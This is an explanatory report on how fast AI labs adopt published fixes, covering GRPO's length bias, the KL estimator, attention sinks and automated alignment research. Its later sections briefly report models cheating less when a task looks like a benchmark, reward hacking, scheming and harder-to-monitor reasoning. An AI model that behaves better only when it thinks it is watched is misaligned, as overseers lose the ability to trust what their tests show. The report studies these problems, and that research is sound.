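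OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, and others used the benchmark to rank the company. The best score had risen only six points in the six months before OpenAI abandoned it, so OpenAI gave up little by leaving, but the evidence it published let others judge the decision. Open training data allows a stronger check. Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which Ai2 reports results. Ai2 has since fixed the error.

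## Which formal diagnoses have labs adopted quickly?

NVIDIA's filter for paraphrased test questions needed a new data pipeline and came about three years after the research NVIDIA cites for it. Other faults come from a single term in a formula, which an engineer can change in a few lines of code. If the engineering work slows labs down, they should fix these faults much sooner.

### Why were long wrong answers cheaper?

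In February 2024, DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which became a common algorithm for training reasoning models. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers and a checker gives each one a reward $R_i$. GRPO then calculates how much better each answer did than the rest of its group, which is called its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

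An older algorithm, PPO, usually trains a second network to estimate how well an answer should do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves computing power. Leaving out its limits on the size of each update and the KL penalty, GRPO changes the model's parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{n_i}\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi(y_{i,t})$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\nabla\log\pi(y_{i,t})$ is the change that would make token $t$ of that answer more probable. Training makes an answer's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

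*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that dividing by $n_i$, the number of tokens in an answer, creates a bias. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1. If one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, each token gets a penalty of 0.01 in the first and 0.001 in the second. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones.

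Dividing by the standard deviation creates a second bias, towards questions that are very easy or very hard. If four of eight answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5. If only one is right, it is 0.33, so the division scales up the harder question about 1.5 times as much.

Liu and colleagues proposed deleting the standard deviation and replacing the answer's length with a constant, such as the maximum length allowed. They called the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". Their derivation shows that neither term belongs in the standard objective, and that without them GRPO is equivalent to an older method, RLOO, up to a constant factor.

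"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" reports that all five open-source versions of PPO it examined also divide the loss by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. The paper suggests that programmers may have carried the division over from pretraining code, where it does no harm because every sequence has the same length.

In their experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, ordinary GRPO kept lengthening answers even as reward gains slowed. The corrected version largely stopped this. On mathematics benchmarks, it made wrong answers much shorter while keeping accuracy about the same. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also supports the mechanism, since a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right answers.

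The bias probably doesn't explain most of the increase in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers, which many researchers had taken as a sign of better reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that the average right answer grew from 621 characters before reinforcement learning to 4,965 afterwards, and the average wrong answer from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, even though the bias favours shorter right answers. The comparison is imperfect because R1-Zero could solve harder questions, which tend to need longer answers.

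### Which labs changed the formula?

*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe published in the same month, divides by the total length of all the answers in a group, so every token in the group counts equally. Mistral did the same in *Magistral* (June 2025) and said it did so to avoid length biases.

Ai2's adoption is the best documented. By December 2025, nine months after the diagnosis, Ai2 was dividing the loss by the total number of tokens in the batch, a change *Olmo 3* credits to *DAPO*. Ai2 also dropped the standard deviation from the advantage calculation. *Olmo 3* credits this change to Liu and colleagues and repeats their explanation of the difficulty bias.

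DeepSeek, which invented GRPO, made only half of the correction. The version of GRPO in its December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2 no longer divides by the standard deviation but still divides by each answer's length (DeepSeek, 2025). The report doesn't cite Liu and colleagues.

| Recipe | Divides each answer's total by | Divides by the standard deviation? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (2024) | Its own length | Yes |
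| *DAPO* (March 2025) | Total length of the group | Yes |
| Dr. GRPO (March 2025) | A constant | No |
| *Olmo 3* (December 2025) | Total length of the batch | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Its own length | No |

DeepSeek may not have needed Dr. GRPO's other change, which was to stop dividing by answer length. Its reward for reasoning tasks includes a length penalty, which discourages rambling directly. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) also gives a theoretical reason to divide by length. It finds that the largest safe training step shrinks as answers get longer. Dividing by length adjusts for this automatically, while Dr. GRPO doesn't adjust for it. The paper also finds that dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO overshoot once a model gets nearly every answer right. DeepSeek's formula is consistent with both results, but the company doesn't give them as its reasons.

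The corrections add almost no computation, and shorter answers make training and use cheaper. A lab could have adopted them to save money, even if it didn't care whether the objective was mathematically correct. By November 2026, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, described Dr. GRPO, *DAPO* and RLOO as standard fixes.

### A biased estimate of the KL penalty

DeepSeek also corrected the way GRPO estimates its KL penalty. Calculating the divergence exactly would mean summing over every possible answer, so GRPO estimates it from the tokens the model generated. If $r$ is the probability the starting model gives a token, divided by the probability the current model gives it, the estimate is

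$$k_3 = r - \log r - 1$$

John Schulman described this estimator in a 2020 blog post. When the tokens come from the current model, its average is exactly the KL divergence. According to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO uses it because it varies less than the simpler estimate $-\log r$ and can't be negative.

But training depends on the estimate's gradient, which shows how the penalty changes with the model's parameters. An estimate can have the right average and still have the wrong gradient, because changing the parameters also changes which tokens the model generates. Differentiating $k_3$ on a fixed set of tokens ignores that effect and multiplies each token's $\nabla\log\pi$ by $1-r$ instead of the correct $-\log r$.

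Suppose the starting model gave a token a probability of 10% and the current model gives it 0.01%, so $r$ is 1,000. The correct multiplier is about −6.9, but $k_3$ produces −999. Training then pushes the token's probability back up about 145 times as hard as it should. DeepSeek explains that these unbounded multipliers make the updates noisy, which can degrade the model's answers and destabilize training.

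The correction multiplies $k_3$ by $w$, the current model's probability for the token divided by the probability from the version that generated it. Since $w$ also depends on the parameters, it adds a term to the gradient, and the multiplier becomes

$$w\,(r - \log r - 1) + w\,(1 - r) = -w\log r$$

The terms in $r$ cancel, so the extreme weights disappear. GRPO already calculates $w$ for another part of its objective, so the correction adds about one multiplication per token.

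DeepSeek published the diagnosis and the correction together, but 22 months after introducing GRPO. The report credits Schulman for the original estimator and cites no one for the correction. It includes no experiment that isolates the correction, so the effect on the model's abilities is unknown. DeepSeek also found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better in mathematics, in which case the correction would matter little there.

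*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), from the same month, also concludes that $k_3$ gives a biased gradient when GRPO uses it in this way. DeepSeek's correction works one token at a time. Correcting the divergence over whole answers would require multiplying the ratios for all their tokens, which would make the estimate very noisy for long answers. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes another fix, which keeps the value of $k_3$ but takes the gradient from a different estimator. That gradient is unbiased only if the answers come from the current version of the model.

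The DeepSeek-V3.2 report describes a similar correction for sampling. DeepSeek excludes very improbable tokens when the model generates practice answers, but the training formula assumes that the model could have chosen any token. DeepSeek now records which tokens were excluded and applies the same exclusions during training. It reports that this helps keep the model from mixing languages.

### Attention sinks

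Attention sinks are a fault in the network's design rather than in its training objective. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which determines how much a token draws on the tokens before it. A head gives every available token a score $x_j$ and converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}$$

The weights always add up to 1. If ten tokens are all irrelevant and each scores −5, each still gets 10% of the attention.

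Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that models deal with this by putting the unneeded attention on the first few tokens, which almost every later token can see. They called these tokens attention sinks. Relying on these sinks causes problems when a chatbot saves memory by discarding the oldest part of a long conversation, because it discards the sinks too.

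Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their meaning. Keeping a few early tokens let existing models process up to 4 million tokens without further training.

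For new models, Xiao and colleagues tested two permanent remedies. One puts a learned placeholder token at the start of every training text. The other, which Evan Miller had proposed earlier in 2023, adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax. In the example with ten irrelevant tokens, this addition would reduce their combined weight from 100% to about 6%. In models with 160 million parameters, the placeholder worked well, but the model with Miller's change still needed several early tokens.

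Other researchers then tried learned versions. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) gave GPT-2 extra vectors to attend to, and these vectors drew most of the attention. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that such additions could absorb the sink, but models performed about equally well without them.

OpenAI adopted a learned version of Miller's formula for its open models in August 2025, 23 months after Xiao and colleagues published their paper:

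$$a_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{x_k}}$$

The number $b$ is different for each head, and a high value lets the head ignore every token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites both Miller and Xiao et al. The larger model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so the change added 2,304 numbers to a network with 117 billion parameters. Half of the layers look back only 128 tokens, so they soon can't attend to the first token and particularly need another way to handle unneeded attention. The model card doesn't give this as a reason for the change or report how the change affected performance.

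The change may not have removed the underlying behavior. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that gpt-oss-20b still produced very large internal values. The paper's hypothesis is that the added term absorbs attention but carries no information, so the model still stores some in the first token.

The design spread after OpenAI published it. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), MiMo-V2-Flash has the same kind of term. The model described in *DeepSeek-V4* has it too, and the paper credits both OpenAI and Xiao and colleagues.

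DeepSeek also borrowed a technique from gpt-oss that has no comparable explanation. It capped certain values inside the network to prevent sudden jumps in the training loss, citing OpenAI for the idea. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the cap worked but that DeepSeek doesn't fully understand why. Labs can evidently adopt effective, low-overhead changes from one another without a theory of why they work.

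Alibaba's Qwen team found a different way to eliminate the sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), they multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. The gate can therefore switch off a head whose output isn't useful for that token. This cut the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and slowed the model by less than 2%.

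Unlike OpenAI, they measured how gating affected the model's ability. In a model with 15 billion parameters, one gate per attention head raised the MMLU score from 58.8 to 60.1, and a more detailed gate raised it to 60.8. Adding 400 million parameters as extra experts left it at 58.8. In a smaller model trained on far more text, gating raised the score by only half a point. Gating also allowed training at speeds that made the ordinary model fail.

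The theory of attention sinks probably didn't lead to this design. Qiu and colleagues compared about 30 gating variants and reported the sink's disappearance as one of their findings. They attribute the better performance partly to the gate making the network more expressive, which is unrelated to sinks.

### Did a theory lead DeepSeek to predict more tokens?

In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing, the usual way of training language models, can prevent them from learning to plan. A model trained this way predicts each token after seeing the correct tokens before it.

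"The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction" tests models on a star-shaped graph with several arms meeting at the centre. The model has to list the points from the centre to a goal at the end of one arm. Only the first step is hard, because the model must work out which arm leads to the goal. In training, it sees the correct first step and can get every later one by following the arm, so it learns that shortcut and never learns to choose an arm. When it has to choose among five arms, it is right only about 20% of the time. One remedy the paper discusses is "teacherless" training, which hides the correct earlier tokens of the answer.

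Nine months later, DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained to predict the next two tokens instead of just one. The V3 technical report gives two reasons: the extra prediction gets more training signal from the same text, and it may help the model plan ahead. The second reason resembles Bachmann and Nagarajan's concern, but DeepSeek credits a different 2024 paper, by Gloeckle and colleagues. *DeepSeek-V4* cites both that paper and work from 2020, so the technique is older than the diagnosis.

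DeepSeek's method also differs from the proposed remedy. The part of the network that predicts the second token still receives the correct first token as input, so training still uses teacher forcing. Predicting one extra token also wouldn't be enough to identify which arm of a long star graph leads to the goal.

DeepSeek had practical reasons to use the method anyway. It reported better results on most benchmarks in its V3 experiments, and the extra predictions can speed up text generation. The method requires only a small additional module and a second term in the loss. In V4, that term has a weight of 0.3 for most of training and 0.1 towards the end. There is no good evidence that Bachmann and Nagarajan influenced the decision.

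### How much can outsiders see?

Not all of these cases were quick. The main papers on attention sinks and on sycophancy appeared within a month of each other in 2023. OpenAI later released gpt-oss, which included the attention change, in the same month as GPT-5, which it had rewarded for being less sycophantic. The attention change involved 2,304 numbers, yet it took about as long to appear in an OpenAI release as the new training reward did. OpenAI could have used the attention change earlier in its closed models, so the real delay may be shorter than 23 months.

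Outsiders know about the attention change because OpenAI released the model's weights, and it had to disclose the extra term for anyone to run the model correctly. The weights don't reveal the formula OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, and its model card includes little more about it than that the techniques were similar to those for o3. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the card whether OpenAI's algorithm ever had a length bias, or whether the company fixed one before Liu and colleagues published their paper.

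Open publication also helps outside researchers find faults. Liu and colleagues could diagnose GRPO because DeepSeek had published its formula, and they could inspect the PPO libraries because their code was public. If a closed lab makes the same mistake, its own staff have to find it. The fast adoptions on record therefore come mostly from labs that publish their methods, and closed labs could be adopting fixes faster or slower than these.

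Even a published formula is weaker evidence than code. All five of those libraries divided by answer length although the PPO formula did not, so DeepSeek's training code could also differ from the objective in its report.

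## What makes an explanation usable in a lab?

Labs don't always adopt a fix quickly, even when it is easy to implement. Ai2 corrected GRPO nine months after Liu and colleagues diagnosed its biases, while OpenAI's small change to attention took 23 months to appear in a release. Something besides the amount of engineering work must affect how soon labs act.

An explanation may be easier to use if it identifies something the lab can change and a number it can track. The change may also need to be cheap and leave the model's abilities intact. A lab might listen more to its own researchers than to outsiders, or act only after users, courts or the press punish it for the failure.

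### Comparing the cases

The table shows how these six conditions apply to twelve cases. The delay is the time from publication of the explanation to the first known release with the change. The letters mark the steps of adoption: acknowledging the explanation (A), measuring the failure (M), changing evaluations (E) and changing training (T).

| Explanation, and who responded | Names a change | Gives a number | Cheap | Abilities intact | Author inside | Outside pressure | Steps | Delay |
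|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in safety training, Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Some | All four | Change came first |
| Biased KL estimate, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Not reported | Yes | No | A, T | Same report |
| Benchmarks reward guessing, Artificial Analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | No | No | A, M, E | 10 weeks |
| GRPO's biases, Olmo 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | A, T | 9 months |
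| Chinchilla law, LLaMA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Improved | No | No | All four by Llama 3 | Under 1 year |
| Benchmarks reward guessing, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accuracy may fall | Yes | Yes | A, M, rest undisclosed | 1 year, link unknown |
| Recitation of long passages, Apertus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | A, M, T | Over 1 year |
| Ratings favour flattery, GPT-5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ratings may fall | No | Yes | All four | 22 months |
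| Attention sinks, gpt-oss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | A, T | 23 months |
| Over-optimized reward models, DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Improved | No | No | A, T | 27 months |
| Filters miss paraphrases, NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | No | Scores may fall | No | No | A, M, T | About 3 years |
| Private training, VaultGemma | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Some | A, M, T | Research model only |

Every explanation in the table names something a lab could change, so this condition doesn't distinguish the fast cases from the slow ones. It does help explain why some theorems are missing from the table. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every realistic proxy reward is hackable, which gives an engineer nothing to change. Kalai and Vempala's bound depends on how many facts appear only once in the training data, which a lab has little control over. Miao and Kearns derived a training change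 from the bound, but it involves repeating examples, which labs work hard to avoid.

Nearly every explanation also comes with a metric, which seems to help most if the lab already tracks it. Every lab tracked its pretraining loss before the Chinchilla paper, but OpenAI's release process didn't yet cover what Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests measured.

The cases differ more clearly in how many resources each change required and whether it weakened the model. Ai2, Meta and the Apertus project adopted outsiders' ideas soonest, and all three made changes that required few resources and didn't weaken their models. The two resource-intensive changes are at the bottom of the table. NVIDIA's filter took about three years, and no frontier lab has announced that it trained its main model with differential privacy.

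But attention sinks and over-optimized reward models also had easy, harmless fixes, and labs took about two years to fix each problem. These faults may not have blocked anything the labs wanted to do at the time. Models with attention sinks worked about as well as models without them, unless someone discarded the start of a long conversation. Over-optimization became a serious obstacle once labs wanted to train reasoning models with much longer reinforcement learning. So a seventh condition may be that the fault gets in the way of the lab's current plans. This condition was added to fit these two cases, so it needs testing on others.

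Having an author inside the lab seems to help, though less than publication dates suggest. Anthropic and DeepSeek had each made their change by the time they published the explanation, but a lab can wait to publish until the change is in place. OpenAI employed three of the four people who wrote the 2025 hallucination preprint, yet Google's models became more cautious sooner than OpenAI's.

Public embarrassment has the clearest effect on when labs change their training. The explanation of sycophancy hardly changed between late 2023 and early 2025, but OpenAI changed its training within four months of the GPT-4o failure. Anthropic cut special-casing by about two-thirds within three months of disclosing it, also without a new theorem. Such pressure can work without a theory, but a theory may still influence which remedy a lab picks. The Apertus developers had legal reasons to prevent recitation,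 and the goldfish loss gave them a way to do it.

Twelve cases can't settle the matter. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations have no case, and several entries in the table are judgment calls. The sample is also biased towards labs that publish, and labs rarely say when they have ignored a paper.

### How does research reach training?

There is little direct evidence, and most of it comes from the labs. The most specific staff account is still from Kutasov and colleagues, who named the Claude models that used their methods. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* web page, about the team that studies how Claude affects people, claims more generally that the company turns the team's findings into changes to Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements.

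Publication lists show what a lab's researchers work on, but not whether the results reach its products. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 14 outputs for Google DeepMind. One is a training method against sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Another is a report that sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret, gave disappointing results on practical tasks.

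DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of neural networks. It now tries to solve safety problems directly and measures its progress by experiment.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. For years it mainly aimed to explain neural networks fully, by splitting them into understandable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools in its production monitors, though Lindsey considers them too unreliable to be the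 main defence.

Demand for this work has also grown. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less from reading what it writes. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. After AI systems attacked real people and computers, Anthropic needed to find out why. Lindsey argues that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

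This is the best direct evidence that labs favour explanations they can use soon. Anthropic had the money and staff to pursue a full theory of its models, but gave priority to partial explanations with an immediate use. The team still studies how models think and how training generalizes, and when it traces the cause of a particular incident, it is also looking for an explanation.

Apollo Research, which tests models for labs but doesn't build its own frontier models, moved in the opposite direction. It had specialized in testing models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing their own goals. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) made these tests the second priority, behind what the company calls a Science of Scheming. The company reasoned that tests of current models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Seven months later, it published its framework for how traits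 spread during reinforcement learning.

Anthropic has to find out what went wrong with a model it already runs, so an explanation that covers one incident may be enough. Apollo wants to predict the behaviour of models that don't exist yet, so it needs an explanation that holds beyond the cases already observed.

### The alchemy dispute

Machine learning researchers were arguing about the value of theory before chatbots became popular. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi accepted an award at NIPS, the field's largest conference, for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. In a speech they had prepared together, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists made real advances in metallurgy, glassmaking and medicine, but they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi thought alchemy was acceptable for a photo-sharing service but not for systems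 that affect health care or public debate.

Rahimi and Recht wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, not grand theories, to show why common methods worked. One of their examples was batch normalization, a popular technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors said it worked because it reduced "internal covariate shift", and Rahimi complained that nobody had established this.

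Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied that engineering has usually come before theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also warned that demanding theory first can do harm, as when researchers neglected neural networks for over a decade despite evidence that they worked.

In 2018, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that batch normalization's benefits had little to do with internal covariate shift. Rahimi and Recht had been right to doubt that explanation, but engineers who believed it had still used the technique successfully.

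Most of the cases in the table fit LeCun's account. Labs were using KL penalties before anyone had measured over-optimization, and removing duplicates before researchers had worked out how repetition affects memorization. The Chinchilla case best supports Rahimi and Recht. For two years, labs spent enormous sums on models that were too large because they trusted a rule based on flawed experiments. Careful experiments corrected the rule, which is close to what the speech had asked for.

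### When trial and error can't find the failure

The steam engine is a reassuring precedent only for failures that engineers can see and survive. A boiler explosion makes a bad design obvious, but a language model's failures might be too rare for tests to catch.

Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one conversation out of every million. If the probability of failure is $q$, the chance that $n$ independent tests all miss it is

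$$(1-q)^n$$

If a model fails in one of every million conversations, a lab that runs 10,000 tests has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. Over a billion conversations with the public, the model would fail about 1,000 times. After $n$ tests without a failure, the lab can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million tests, assuming the tests resemble real use.

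The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, hopes that theory can get around this limit. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan in which researchers would watch training to detect structure as the model acquires it. They would use that structure to improve an estimator, a procedure that uses the model's internal workings to calculate how it behaves across a range of inputs. The estimator would give the probability of a catastrophic failure, even if no test had produced one, and the lab would then train the model to lower that probability.

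This would meet two of the table's conditions, since it would give a lab a number and a way to act on it. But Winer calls it a "hoped-for pipeline", and even a lab that agrees with the argument can't adopt it yet. The first thing missing is a set of estimators that work on a wide range of models.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related argument for understanding models from the inside. People can currently discover that a jailbreak exists only by finding one that works, but if they could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. Lindsey's update suggests that this is still a long way off, and that Anthropic wants less complete tools in the meantime.

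Tests can also miss a common failure if the model behaves better when it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, cheated much less in peralice's experiment when the prompt described the task as a benchmark. A lab that relied on such tests could make a model better at recognizing them and mistake this for better behaviour. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, but the lab might notice it with an explanation of what its training rewards.

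Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, judged most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), but he remained very worried about future ones. The essay, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, includes a graph by Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, on which the possible difficulty of AI safety ranges from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine as one of the points in between. If AI safety is about as hard as the steam engine was, LeCun's precedent applies, and labs can learn from failures as they occur.

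Trial and error can work on some hidden failures too. Researchers can create a failure deliberately, as Betley and colleagues did by training GPT-4o on insecure code, and then test remedies. Monitoring after release will also catch some rare failures, which is enough when the first few do little damage. The case for theory is strongest for failures that are both rare and irreversible, but labs have the fewest examples of these to build or check a theory with.

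### Can AI agents do the missing research?

Labs may also neglect explanations because they have too few people to turn them into training methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers is holding back alignment. They had AI agents work on training a strong model with supervision from only a weaker one. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents closed 97% of the performance gap between the weaker model and a strong model trained on correct answers. This took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

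In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied the approach to ten failures, including sycophancy, hallucination, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods and tried them on small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, training with each method for about 30 minutes on a single chip.

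The agents' score on each benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

Raising a score from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by ignoring one benchmark. The evaluator also rejected any method that significantly lowered performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or instruction following.

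For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it in 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

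These results could change how research reaches a lab. Each run began with four agents surveying the published literature, so a useful idea could get into a training experiment without anyone at the lab reading the paper. But conditions were favourable, as in most of the fast cases in the table. Someone had already chosen the failure, built benchmarks for it and set up experiments that needed few resources. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls such problems "number-go-up tasks" and points out that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

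The agents also didn't need to know why a method worked, an approach Rahimi and Recht might have called alchemy. They had to write down the method's motivation before training, so they couldn't invent a rationale afterwards, but they were scored only on the result.

Choosing what to study is harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better, then compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and another researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

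The test is small, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for each model, so even Fable's 60% is hard to tell from guessing. Fable scored higher, 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

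The researchers also found the task hard, agreeing with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed their ratings. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed them and kept only their strong preferences. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by also dropping pairs with similar scores. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If experts barely agree on which proposals are promising, which explanations a lab pursues will depend partly on who reads them.

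Other tests suggest that models are better at running an investigation than at choosing one. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight fixed research problems and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task, although the confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what scientists published the following year. The models anticipated the broad directions but did much worse at predicting the concrete approaches.

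Agents might therefore shorten the delay only for explanations that already come with a good benchmark. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three such projects at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, argues that people also need better tools for inspecting the agents' work and judging whether it is useful. Mistakes are most dangerous when no benchmark can expose them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that a lab could accumulate convincing but wrong evidence that a dangerously misaligned model is safe, even if none of the agents producing the evidence was trying to deceive anyone.
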